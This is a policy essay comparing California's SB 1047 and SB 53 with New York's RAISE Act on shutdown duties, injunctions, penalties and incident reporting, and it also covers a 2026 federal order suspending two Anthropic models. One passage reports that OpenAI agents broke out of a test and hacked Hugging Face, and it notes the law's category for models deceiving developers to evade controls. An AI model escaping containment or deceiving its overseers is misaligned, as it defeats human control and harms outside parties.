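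A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

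SB 53 contains no shutdown requirement. The closest provision requires a company's framework to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents. If a company wrote in its framework that it would take a model offline after an incident, it would have to do so. But the law does not require that commitment, and a company can change its framework and publish its justification up to 30 days later.

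Only the Attorney General may sue for a civil penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing it. Under the final text of SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of compute could have reached $100 million.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, records that the cap had been $10 million until shortly before, and that the same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee described these changes as a response to opponents' concerns, while Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, described them as a weakening of the bill after industry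 lobbying.

SB 53 provides for injunctions only in its section on whistleblowers. An employee who handles safety risks and suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a court for a temporary order, for example to get the job back. The company cannot suspend that order by appealing. The order does not restrict the model that the employee warned about.

The Attorney General might seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law instead, because SB 53, like SB 1047, preserves remedies under other laws. Even if that worked, a judge could only order the company to do what SB 53 requires, such as publishing or following its framework. SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, so the state would need a different legal ground, perhaps public nuisance, to take one offline.

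### New York's RAISE Act, before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) imposed no shutdown duty and did not name shutdown or deletion orders. It included the two provisions that would have mattered most in a California court. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction against a violation even before anyone was harmed.

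"Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A judge could therefore have stopped a company both from offering a dangerous model to customers and from using it in its own business.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. This overstates the power, since the attorney general could only have sued and a judge would have decided. But companies would have had to guess what "unreasonable" meant until a court ruled on it, and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins.

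Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and signed a rewrite she had negotiated with lawmakers on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite, which the New York State Senate (2026) had printed in January, repealed the original provisions and replaced them with a close copy of SB 53. It removed both the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk and the general power to seek injunctions.

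The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a literal count was 19 March. The stronger version may therefore have been in force in New York, at least on paper, for eight days before the rewrite postponed everything to 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* fairly describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but the provisions that could have stopped a model were not transparency requirements.

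One new rule resembles a license in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as ownership and contact information, and the regulator has no stated power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

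The table compares the remedies under each text.

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 enrolled | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown duty | Yes, unless the developer made a positive safety determination | Yes | No | No | No |
| Named shutdown or deletion order | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| General injunctive relief | Yes, after harm or with an imminent risk | Yes | No; whistleblowers only | Yes | No |
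| Money penalties | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; only after harm or with an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing |

### How disclosure became the model

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

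The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. It reasoned that AI companies know the most about their own models, so lawmakers and outside experts need access to that knowledge. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning of what happens when companies keep their research on risks to themselves. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily.

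Wiener announced a rewritten SB 53 three weeks later. His release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new provisions as drawing on the group's recommendations. In another release, he described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. This addressed part of his complaint about the veto, since a company can now be fined for ignoring the safety framework it publishes. SB 53 did not restore the limits that SB 1047 would have imposed regardless of what a company had promised.

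The experts' report was one cause. Another was the controversy over SB 1047, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found was partly why several states had moved towards transparency and away from liability. Hochul's rewrite then brought New York's law close to California's.

### Is disclosure a better first step?

The case for disclosure starts from uncertainty about when to regulate. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie report written by Scott Singer (lead writer), Ziosi, Cuéllar and others, argues that governments risk locking in ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they act too late. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime, at modest cost. That evidence could also help a later shutdown case, because a judge deciding whether a model is dangerous could read the company's own assessments and incident reports.

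Disclosure requirements were also politically achievable. Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Although SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, it may well protect people better because it became law.

The argument against SB 53 is that a company could comply fully and still keep a dangerous model running. Suppose a company publishes a lax framework, follows it to the letter, and then tells the police that its model is helping someone plan an attack. It has done everything SB 53 requires, and the law gives the state no power to stop the model if the company refuses to do so. Under the enrolled SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to enforce the ban on making such a model available.

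Events in 2026 also raised doubts about how much the state would learn under SB 53. OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials decided that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behavior. KQED reported that the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

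The RAISE Act as passed had a broader test. It covered incidents in which a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face hack might well have qualified. New York replaced this test with California's when it rewrote the act.

Wiener told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

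Experts still disagree about how to test a model and what level of risk is acceptable, which is a strong argument against detailed rules on either. It is a much weaker argument against the shutdown duty, because a company can make sure it is able to turn off its own servers before the science of AI risk is settled. Lawmakers could also have added that duty to a disclosure law without giving courts any new power.

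### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and no lawsuit under it appears to have become public by early December. The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature its first summary of incidents by 1 January 2027, and the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by the same date. In November, Ziosi still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

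New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027, the effective date given in the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

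The main threat to these laws is federal action. President Trump has issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI, which Wiener called outrageous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The draft would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. It would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but no such bar appears to have become law.

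### The federal withdrawal of June 2026

While the states were settling on disclosure, the federal government took two models off the market without a court order. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order, but Anthropic said it cited national security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

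Ten days earlier, the White House had set up a voluntary scheme for government review of new models. The executive order creating it expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Commerce order imposed the preclearance that the White House had ruled out. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also describes the result as licensing in practice.

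Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to prove to a judge that a developer had breached a published law. The Commerce Department acted on its own authority, and nobody outside the department could check its order against a public standard. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that the export rules were a strained fit for it. Anthropic could have sued, but it would have had fewer arguments because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

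By Anthropic's account, the order also had a different target, restricting who could have access to the models without forbidding Anthropic to run them. Anthropic shut them down worldwide because it could not tell its users apart. The order did not require Anthropic to delete the weights. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them, which it could not have done if a deletion order had reached every copy.

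Anthropic had disabled the models on the day of the order, although no law required it to be able to do so. The shutdown duty in SB 1047 would probably not have been much of a burden for a company that runs its models on servers it controls.
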